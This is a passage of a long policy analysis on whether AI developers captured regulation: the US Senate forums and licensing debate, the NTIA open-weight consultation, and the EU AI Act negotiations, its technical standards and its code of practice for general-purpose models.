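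That was an exaggeration. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) also exaggerated in claiming that the first forum had invited only technology executives. The guests included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation, and Deborah Raji, who researches how to audit algorithms, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum*. But industry did dominate the session that received the most attention.

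Later sessions included a wider range of people. Of the 108 people who attended the first six, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Organisations that build, host or promote open models also took part. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, attended the second forum, and the model-sharing company Hugging Face attended the fourth. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, attended the sixth, and Stability AI, which makes image generators, the seventh. At the last forum, on national security, the participants were again mostly from industry, with two civil society groups and one union alongside many technology and defence companies.

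Open-weight developers therefore had access, but nobody had to answer them. The fourth forum gave 16 guests two hours, an average of at most seven and a half minutes each. One guest who wanted to talk about discrimination in banking never got a second turn. At the first forum, every guest had raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should regulate AI. That told senators very little, because supporters of a licence, a privacy law or a subsidy with conditions would all have raised their hands. In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap that called for $32 billion a year in public spending on AI outside defence but did not propose a licensing agency.

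### How a licence can shut out rivals

Much of the cost of getting a licence is the same however many customers a company has. Suppose that tests, audits, security and legal work cost $20 million per model (an invented figure), and that two developers each charge customers $20 a month. A developer with 100 million customers would pay 20 cents per customer, or about seven hours of revenue. A start-up with one million customers would pay $20 per customer, or a full month of revenue. The start-up must also pay its staff while it waits for approval, possibly with nothing to sell.

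An open-weight developer may give its model away and have no paying customers to cover the cost of a licence. The conditions attached to the licence could be an even bigger problem. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off if it loses its licence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball, notes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor how people use their models. They also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, or guarantee that safeguards will stay in place, because anyone with the weights can remove them, usually at little cost. A rule that every licensed developer must monitor its users would therefore amount to a ban on open release, even if the licence were free.

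Altman's threshold would protect small developers at first, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains why that protection might not last. Ball expects the cost of a given AI capability to fall about tenfold in a year. If a model that just reaches the threshold costs $100 million to train today, an equally capable one would cost $10 million next year and $1 million the year after. A fixed capability threshold would soon cover companies far smaller than OpenAI.

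The agency could keep raising the threshold, but if the threshold marks a real danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, a model that crosses it is just as dangerous when a small company trains it. A threshold based on computing power would exempt small developers for longer but would miss models that achieve more with less of it. Ball gives the example of reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Many thresholds written before these models appeared would not have covered them. Policymakers have to choose between burdening small firms and missing some dangerous models, and that choice would be just as hard if no incumbent had lobbied for a licence.

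Incumbents could also gain an advantage by advising on the tests. Altman told the senators that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had used for GPT-4, its most advanced model at the time. He offered to send Senator John Kennedy a list of dangerous capabilities to test for, and to recommend people who could run the agency. Congress needed this kind of help because few people outside the companies had tested such a model. But a developer whose own procedures become the official test has already done most of the work needed to comply. Its rivals would have to adapt to a test designed around someone else's product, and possibly around the assumption that the developer controls all access to the model. Information capture could work this way under a licensing scheme, though the Senate never got far enough with one for this to happen.

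### The charge of capture

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, made the accusation in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the laws removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists were people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source software. In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name of attempting regulatory capture.

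On 31 October 2023, a day after Biden signed an executive order on AI, Mozilla published a milder version of the argument that attracted much wider support. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepted that people can misuse open models, but held that the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the belief that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. It did not oppose regulation in general, mention licensing or use the phrase "regulatory capture".

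The statement collected 1,821 signatures. LeCun signed, as did people from Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and the French developer Mistral, all of whom stood to gain from light rules on open models. But so did critics of the technology industry such as Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. Abeba Birhane, who later led the study of capture tactics in news articles, and Audrey Tang also signed. Many of these people had no financial reason to protect Meta or Mistral, and their support makes it hard to dismiss the competition argument as corporate lobbying. However, the signatories stated that they held different views on how developers should manage and release open models, so signing did not imply opposition to any particular rule.

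Mozilla was concerned about concentration but still supported regulation. After attending the sixth forum, it wrote on its blog that binding rules should be part of the response to AI. Its president, Mark Surman, urged the senators to pass a general privacy law, but he suspected that some people who used fear of future risks to attack open source were "possibly self-interested".

### The case for the proposal's supporters

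Altman's answer was that his proposal exempted smaller developers. He had told the Senate that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that small companies and open-source projects needed room to work. Whatever his motives, his plan would not have required every start-up to apply for a licence. The critics had a better argument about what would happen to the exemption over a few years than about the proposal itself.

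Many supporters of strict rules also had no stake in the incumbents, and some had asked for measures that would hurt those companies. In March 2023 Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. A pause would have hurt OpenAI first, and its chief executive rejected the idea at the hearing. Some signatories did have commercial interests, including Musk and the head of Stability AI. But it is difficult to describe Russell and Bengio as bootleggers, and Yandle's account leaves open the possibility that the Baptists were right about alcohol.

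Guests at the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks, told Miller that the group quickly rejected the accusation that companies like OpenAI were raising alarm to keep competitors out. The group included people from OpenAI and Anthropic, but also from Andreessen Horowitz. Russell said the guests who put the probability of an AI catastrophe at zero were almost exactly the ones with a financial interest in AI.

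A company can benefit from accusing others of regulatory capture, just as it can benefit from a licensing rule. Wei and colleagues include statements by Andreessen, LeCun and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, among their examples of accusations that seem to suit the accuser's interests. If Congress had dropped licensing because it feared capture, Meta would have saved compliance costs and Andreessen's portfolio companies would have faced fewer obstacles. The accusation could still be true. Altman's interest in a licence was as plain as Andreessen's interest in stopping one, but neither interest shows whether the licence would have protected the public.

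It is more useful to ask what people who allege capture would do instead. Hawley wanted to replace the agency with lawsuits, which companies might have disliked even more. Mozilla wanted privacy law, transparency and other binding rules. Miller described Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto as appearing to equate regulating AI with murder. Critics who reject one design because of the risk of capture and then offer another give legislators an alternative to consider. If the risk counts against every design, it also counts against food safety and aviation law, and the argument leads to the weak regulation that most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared.

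### Who pays for expertise in Congress

A related dispute concerned the people advising legislators. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was supporting the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would focus officials on speculative catastrophes rather than present harms such as discrimination. Some also thought the foundation's priorities, which included licensing, would help companies it had ties to. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

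Horizon answered that it did not direct its fellows' policy work. The programme's defenders could add that Congress is short of technical staff, and that the usual alternative is to rely on companies for advice.

Because a foundation is not a regulated firm, its influence is regulatory capture only if it serves as a channel for one. The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic are a good reason to ask whether it did, and for fellows to disclose who pays them. To show capture, someone would need to find a provision that a fellow had written or blocked, establish that the companies wanted that result, and explain how it harmed the public. Critics of the programme described a network of funding and shared beliefs, which falls well short of showing capture. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding as a remedy for industry influence, and large philanthropic grants are one of the few sources available.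 But in AI, many of the people with the money and interest to make such grants have also invested in the companies.

### The consultation on open-weight models

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, but it did not require them to get a licence. It treated open weights as an unsettled question and required the Commerce Department to consult the private sector, academia, civil society and others, then report to the president. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, did this work.

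On 26 February 2024, NTIA requested comment on the risks and benefits of making the weights of powerful general-purpose models widely available, and on suitable policy and regulation (NTIA, 2024). It asked about effects on the economy, communities and individuals as well as on national security. This breadth mattered because start-ups and university researchers would have had much less to say about security alone.

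NTIA received 332 written comments and put them online. The respondents included large business groups such as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the Software & Information Industry Association, which represents about 375 companies (SIIA, *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment*, 2024). Among civil society groups, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, organised a joint letter urging the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024).

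On 30 July 2024, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict them, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2024). It advised the government to collect evidence, partly by encouraging standards and supporting research, and then evaluate it.

The conclusion depended on marginal risk analysis, which Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) describes as assessing the specific risks of open weights instead of the risks of AI in general. If a criminal can get the same help from a closed model or a search engine, publishing the weights adds little danger, and restricting them would lose the benefits while preventing little harm. The method is reasonable, but it favours openness when evidence is scarce, because the comparison leaves out risks that nobody has measured yet. It also works best when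 someone keeps measuring, since published weights stay public even after the evidence changes.

### Whether the wider ecosystem changed the outcome

The advice was close to what Mozilla and its allies had wanted, and the Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) welcomed it. Their arguments about competition, research and access all appear in NTIA's reasoning, and it is plausible that they helped. But the order had asked an open question and had not proposed a restriction, so the comments had no official position to overturn. NTIA was writing advice, not a binding rule, and had no legal duty to answer objections. Its staff might have reached the same conclusion from the technical evidence even if half of the respondents had stayed silent.

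Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, wanted the same result as the academics and campaigners. OpenAI and Google had more to gain from limits on open models than Meta, which had more to lose. Becker's model of competing pressure groups fits these events better than the hope that outsiders will restrain an industry, because the industry was already divided. The outsiders added credibility, since officials have a reason to listen to a digital rights group defending open models that they would not have if only Meta were asking.

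Licensing made even less progress. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation that included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, although Hawley had warned in May about captured agencies. Congress did not enact it. The accusation of capture may have weakened support for the idea, but most ambitious technology bills fail in Congress even without such an accusation. Under the two-part definition, the licensing campaign was not regulatory capture, because it did not produce a policy. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, including its reporting duty for large models.

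By then Altman's position was changing too. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his call for a licensing agency two years earlier. If he had wanted a licence mainly to keep out competitors, he had more reason to want one in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model. His change of mind is therefore hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the capture theory, or with the view that his 2023 testimony was a settled commitment to oversight. The political climate had changed, and a company that expects a friendly government may prefer light rules for everyone to strict rules that hurt its rivals more. By 2026 the federal debate had moved on to a White House accord and a bill that a developer had drafted.

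## The EU AI Act: negotiating duties for general-purpose models, then writing the technical standards

While the US Senate was discussing a licence that it never enacted, the European Union was finishing a law that binds AI developers. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the elected European Parliament each wrote its own version, and the three institutions then settled their differences in closed talks called trilogues. The Act left much of its technical detail to a private standards committee, so companies that had lobbied over the law could keep shaping it there after it passed.

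### Who should carry the duties

The Commission's proposal would have regulated AI by use, banning a few uses, setting strict requirements for "high-risk" ones in areas such as hiring, education and policing, and leaving most others alone. General-purpose models have no single use, so the proposal largely left out their developers.

If a ten-person company rents a model from OpenAI and builds a tool for ranking job applicants, the tool is high-risk under the Act. The company has to manage the risks, document how the tool works and check the data for bias, but it didn't choose the model's training data and can't see it. If the law regulates only uses of AI, the company is still responsible for the model. If the model's developer has duties too, it can test and document the model once, and all its customers can rely on the results.

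Large developers wanted the duties to depend on how a model was used. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission that regulation should target risky applications, not the technology behind them, and OpenAI had argued the same shortly before it released ChatGPT. The argument has some force, since the same model can write a birthday poem or reject a job applicant, and only the second use needs strict oversight. This approach would also have moved most of the cost of compliance from developers to their customers.

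Some of those customers had already objected. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, complained in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* that Big Tech wanted to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. It said small firms cannot afford to train such models, so they depend on the handful of companies that can. Its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators* asked for a better balance of obligations between large developers and smaller firms, and for small firms to take part in setting standards.

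### Lobbying and the drafts of 2022 and 2023

Most of the evidence on the lobbying comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, which draws on official meeting registers and documents from freedom of information requests. Because the group campaigns against corporate influence and thinks lawmakers should treat Big Tech as they treat tobacco companies, its figures are more useful than its conclusions.

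Senior Commission officials had reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023 when the count was made. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them (87%), civil society had 12, and academics had one. Google alone had ten. Wei and colleagues give a lower industry share, 77%, which may cover different months. Members of the European Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI by mid-October, 185 of them with industry. Civil society's share was about a tenth, down from 13% in 2019–2022. These figures measure only access, so the drafts are better evidence of influence.

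In late 2022 the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out the details later. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* attributes this delay to pressure from American companies.

In March 2023 the two members steering the Act through Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, went much further. They proposed a high-risk label for systems that write complex text without human oversight, such as ChatGPT. Members registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other. By June, Parliament had dropped the label and created separate duties for what it called foundation models. Developers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that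 a machine had produced the content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

Corporate Europe Observatory regards the change as a lobbying success. It may have been, but Axel Voss, a conservative member, had publicly objected that the March plan would label many harmless activities high-risk, and Benifei and Tudorache needed votes. The June text was weaker than their first idea but stricter on developers than anything the Commission or the Council had written. Developers didn't treat it as a victory. Sam Altman said OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply, and later took this back.

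During the trilogues the companies sent member states detailed amendments, some of which survive in the Swedish government's files. Google wanted the rules to cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft preferred Parliament's text to the Council's, but wanted to delete the references to independent experts and to exempt models that a developer had not put on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the copyright summary. Meta submitted a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' working document, with Meta's wording in the column for the agreed text. Few campaign groups could have produced anything similar. The US government also helped the companies by suggesting in August that experts who checked a model need only be "sufficiently" independent.

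By October the negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable" models, with regular checks by independent auditors. Google wanted them to reject the tier altogether. Microsoft sent governments an updated position asking them to regulate only the most capable models, four days before the press reported the proposed tier on 17 October. Microsoft evidently knew about the confidential talks while they were going on, a kind of access that registers of meetings do not record.

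The negotiators were also deciding when a system counts as high-risk. Both companies that use AI in their own products and those that train large models pressed them on this. Uber, for example, objected to labelling every AI system used in employment as high-risk. In late October the negotiators agreed in principle that a company could decide, under certain conditions, that its system posed no significant risk even though it was used in a high-risk area. More than 100 civil society organisations had called this a dangerous loophole, and Parliament's own legal service had warned that it gave producers too much discretion. The negotiators adjusted the details but kept the exemption, and they had no duty to give the critics a reasoned answer.

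### Self-regulation and the European developers

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy came out against binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, and the whole Act seemed at risk. The three governments proposed in an informal paper that developers regulate themselves through company pledges and codes of conduct. According to DW, this would spare European companies such as Aleph Alpha, a German competitor of OpenAI.

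France had similar hopes for Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring by three former Google and Meta researchers. It had raised €105 million within four weeks and employed 18 people. One of its advisers, Cédric O, a former French minister for the digital economy, wrote that the proposed duties would in effect prohibit European language models. He and the chairman of Airbus helped to organise an open letter in which 150 European companies opposed the duties. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million, and the economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI at home.

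This is good evidence of motive and access, but it doesn't show how much the start-ups changed their governments' minds. A French government that wanted a national AI industry had reason to oppose strict duties even without lobbying from Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) nevertheless concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha, together with Big Tech, had captured the process. In late February 2024, weeks after the deal on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which Jacobin (2024) treated as the end of a David-and-Goliath story. The partnership weakened the case for lenient rules as a way to build an independent European rival, but it doesn't show that Microsoft was behind Mistral's lobbying in 2023.

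Trade associations joined the campaign. On 23 November, the leaders of national digital associations noted in DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023) that only 8% of European companies used AI. They asked lawmakers not to regulate new European developers "out of existence", ITPro reported, and estimated that compliance could cost a start-up well over €300,000, according to Finextra. Four days later, other associations representing European and international technology firms criticised the proposals in DOT Europe's *Why Proposed Regulations Miss the Mark on Tech Neutrality and Risk-Based Control* (2023).

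The DIGITAL SME Alliance took the opposite side, warning that self-regulation would push compliance work down the supply chain to the small firms that build on the models. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published before the talks of 6 December, it asked for duties that rose with the size of the model. It also wanted outside bodies to assess large foundation models, according to Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes*. It argued that compliance should happen "at the source", where most of the risk arises, so that small firms would face lower costs and have more legal certainty. A compliance bill of €300,000 supports this position as much as DIGITALEUROPE's, because a small firm would pay less if the model's developer had already done part of the work.

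The alliance therefore opposed what the European developers wanted, although it did not object to them as European companies. Its demands concerned large providers, and a tiered system might well have put a firm of Mistral's size in the lower tier. The dispute was about who pays for compliance, and a software firm in Lisbon has the same interest in that question whether it rents its model from an American or a French company.

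The episode is a good test of the idea that more industry voices mean less capture. In November 2023, Mistral, Aleph Alpha, the 150 signatories of the open letter and the national trade associations were all asking for fewer duties on model developers, much as Google and Microsoft were. Adding these European voices strengthened the developers' case, because a government could now present it as a defence of European start-ups. The alliance was the business group that added a conflicting interest. Downstream firms were divided, since many of the letter's signatories would use AI models, not train them. These signatories apparently worried more about losing access to good models, or paying more for them, than about inheriting the duties.

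Officials also have to find out who finances a group that claims to speak for small firms. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, gives examples from earlier EU laws on digital markets and services. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft help fund Allied for Startups, and Google funded the EU work of a council that sent Parliament voting advice on behalf of small businesses. When journalists contacted the businesses named, most did not remember signing. Allied for Startups denies that its sponsors influence its positions, and the council replied that its partnership with Google is public. The DIGITAL SME Alliance's stance is more convincing because the alliance argued against the developers on a point where its members had money at stake.

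### The compromise

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. A document from the Council of the EU describes the compromise under discussion as "very limited obligations" backed by codes of practice. All developers of general-purpose models would evaluate their models and keep documentation that downstream firms could use to comply. Developers of models that posed "systemic risk" would have further duties, and negotiators proposed to identify these models by the computing power used in training and the number of business users.

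The final Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, kept this structure. It presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add other models, taking into account how many businesses use them. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Those who release a model openly under a free licence escape the documentation duties unless it poses systemic risk, which suited Mistral. The developers' requests of 2023 had mixed success:

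| Request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Regulate applications, not the technology (Microsoft) | Binding duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| Reject the top tier (Google) | A top tier for models with systemic risk |
| Delete references to independent experts (Microsoft) | Developers may evaluate their own models |
| Drop the summary of copyrighted training data (Google, Microsoft, Meta) | A public summary of all training content, and a policy on copyright |
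| Cover energy efficiency, not environmental impact (Microsoft) | Energy use recorded in documents for regulators, not for the public |

The duties are law and the Commission can fine developers who breach them, so SOMO's claim that self-regulation prevailed is inaccurate. Corporate Europe Observatory and two allied groups were closer to the truth when they complained that general-purpose AI had escaped most of the rules. The small firms got the documentation they needed from developers but not the outside assessment.

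That missing assessment is the best candidate for regulatory capture. The plan under discussion in October included auditors, Microsoft and the US government had asked for less outside scrutiny, and the final text doesn't require auditors. But the trilogues were secret and nobody published a reason for the change. The negotiators may have yielded to Microsoft or to three governments with industrial ambitions, or they may have dropped the auditors because few independent organisations could audit such a model in 2023. Even on the worst reading, this would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the Act still gives developers duties they would not otherwise have had.

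### Why a technical standard has legal force

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level and to use suitably representative data. It does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how much bias a hiring tool may show. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards to fill in such details. Both bodies are made up of national standards organisations, and they work together on AI through a joint committee called JTC 21.

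Experts in this committee's working groups draft a harmonised standard, the national organisations collect public comments and vote on it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching part of the Act. A company can prove compliance another way, but without that presumption, and most will prefer the standard. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 that the public has a right to read them.

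The EU has regulated products such as toys and medical devices this way since 1985. The AI Act is the first law to use the method for fundamental rights, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (January 2025). A laboratory can test whether a toy catches fire, but whether a hiring tool treats women fairly is partly a moral and legal question. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the work, warned that a company could follow every step of a standard on bias and still sell a system that discriminates.

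SOMO blames the choice of method on an expert group the Commission set up in 2018, in which 37 of 56 experts represented the technology industry. That is possible, but the Commission would probably have chosen its usual method for product safety anyway.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership, and their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who appeared to be members.

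| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies supplied 55% of the members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, most of which had one member each. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each. Consultants do not have to declare their clients.

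The list was incomplete, because the Commission knew of more than 200 registered experts. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias, but the list could overrepresent industry if corporate staff advertise such work on LinkedIn more than campaigners do. In its January 2025 *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, the Commission accepted that industry had the majority. A year later it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may differ partly because they use different categories, since a self-employed consultant could count as an independent in one and as industry in the other. An open list of members and their clients would show who works for industry.

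Participant numbers also understate the difference between attending meetings and writing the standards. One official on a national committee said that about 20 people follow the work in practice and at most five write the text. Companies pay membership fees to a national standards organisation, cover their experts' travel, and can spare staff for several hours a week. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents. Taking part was a full-time job for Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation.

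The EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers, and gives them the right to take part in writing standards. Each receives an average of between €366,000 and €1.65 million a year for its work on all standards, not just those for the Act. They can comment, propose text and lead groups, but they can't vote on a finished draft. The small-business organisation chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which is responsible for some of the most important standards for the Act.

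National delegations cast the votes. A multinational can join the committee that decides the delegation's position in each country where it has an office, while a small German firm can join only Germany's. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations, although heads of delegation have to present their national committee's agreed position. Ireland's standards organisation held a plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission saw no problem in this and noted that a university hosted the next plenary.

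### The case for industry expertise

Companies know how AI systems behave in use and which tests they can run. They are also the main users of standards, and a standard that nobody can follow does not protect anyone. The European Commission used these arguments when it refused to apply its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee. Those rules would bar anyone whose company sells AI systems. The Commission also described checks on the committee. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found a number of problems, and Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after publication.

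A dispute over quality management shows that the checks can work. An insider told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also editing the European one. Other experts objected that the international standard dealt with how a company organises itself, while the Act deals with product safety. Its idea of risk would also have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled that the international standard did not meet the Act's requirements. The critics had their own expertise, and an official body had the power to reject the text, so the companies did not get their preferred option.

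The need for expertise does not explain why the public can't know whom the experts work for. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Commission answered that drafts are not yet law, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In an April 2026 letter, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called the closed minutes and membership lists significant issues, given the legal status of the standards. On 27 November 2026, she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman can only recommend such a change.

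### Late standards and the digital omnibus

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and companies might have to comply without the standards that were supposed to explain how. According to MLex, the DIGITAL SME Alliance warned that enforcement was behind schedule and that most standards were still drafts.

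In mid-2025 dozens of European start-ups asked the EU to pause the Act. Days later, BeBeez reported, so did a coalition of larger firms and start-ups whose signatories included Mistral's founders, Mercedes-Benz and Siemens Energy. In November the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules. Parliament approved the part on AI on 16 June 2026, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness. The rules for sensitive uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

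Industry wanted a delay and got one, but the missing standards were also a real problem, especially for small firms that cannot pay lawyers to interpret the Act. Calling the delay capture would require evidence that companies slowed the standards down on purpose. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected this, but nobody has produced that evidence. A committee that decides by consensus on a subject this new could easily have been late without sabotage.

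However, the arrangement rewarded delay. A company that preferred no rules had a seat on the committee, and the rules would be postponed if the committee finished late. The Act lets the Commission issue its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so and might publish guidance instead. A credible threat to use this power would have given companies a reason to finish on time.

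Critics of strict regulation weren't satisfied either. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus bought time but made mostly cosmetic changes. The omnibus did add some prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026, including one on apps that create fake nude images.

The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026, Ingenieros.es reported. It gives Europe its own standard on quality management, the subject of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. The other standards were still in development that month, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date.

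The duties for general-purpose models, which nearly blocked the Act in 2023, were not postponed. They have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It has not requested standards for these models and instead refers developers to a code of practice.

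## The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act says little about how developers of general-purpose models should carry out their duties, and the Commission left the detail to a code of practice. The drafting ran from September 2024 to July 2025 and involved about 1,000 people, making it the largest multi-stakeholder process in AI regulation so far.

The Commission's own guidelines tell officials to seek a whole spectrum of views so that particular interests do not skew the result, a danger the guidelines call "regulatory capture". *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland et al., 2026), a Transparency International EU report, quotes this passage and accuses the Commission of ignoring it on another law. The Commission did consult widely on the code, but critics complained that the companies the code would bind had better access than everyone else.

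### What the code does in law

The code is voluntary and creates no legal obligations of its own, as the law firm Paul, Weiss explains. A developer that signs can use the code to show how it meets its obligations under the Act, and one that refuses has to show this another way. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk.

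Unlike a harmonised standard, the code carries no presumption of compliance, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has met its duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. To encourage companies to sign, the Commission promised a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as an aid to compliance while outside bodies develop technical standards. No standards have yet been requested for these models, so the code has become the main guide.

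Because the code was voluntary, developers had leverage that no other participant had. If Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all refused to sign, the Commission would have spent a year on a document that hardly anyone used. Meta's top lobbyist said early in 2025 that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google also cast doubt on whether it would sign. A publisher or a human rights group could only threaten to walk out, which would have left the companies with less opposition.

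The Commission also had some leverage, because the Act allowed it to set common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Doing so would have meant more work and a fight with the US government, but having the option limited how much the developers could gain by refusing.

### How the drafting worked

The Commission's AI Office, the unit that supervises general-purpose models, opened a public consultation in July 2024 and received about 430 submissions. In September the Commission appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce those risks, and how companies should manage them internally. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 call for a pause in AI training, chaired the group on technical measures.

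The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, and participants sent written comments on each one through online surveys. Participants also met in working groups and large plenary sessions, and the chairs met model providers in separate workshops. The chairs then wrote the final version without publishing another draft for comment. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the code on 10 July.

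The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including small firms, academics, safety experts, copyright holders and civil society. That figure counts everyone who had some chance to contribute, and far fewer wrote anything. The Commission holds about 354 feedback forms on the first draft. For the second and third drafts, participants could file a general form and separate forms for particular working groups, so the totals are hard to compare with the first. Between those two drafts, however, the number of forms fell by roughly 30% for both general feedback (from about 229 to 158) and the working group on risk assessment (from about 150 to 107).

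The chairs released the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March and gave participants until 30 March to reply. Some of those who did not reply may have been satisfied by then, but others may have run out of time. A company with a policy department in Brussels can answer a long technical document in 19 days more easily than a writers' association can.

### The complaint about privileged access

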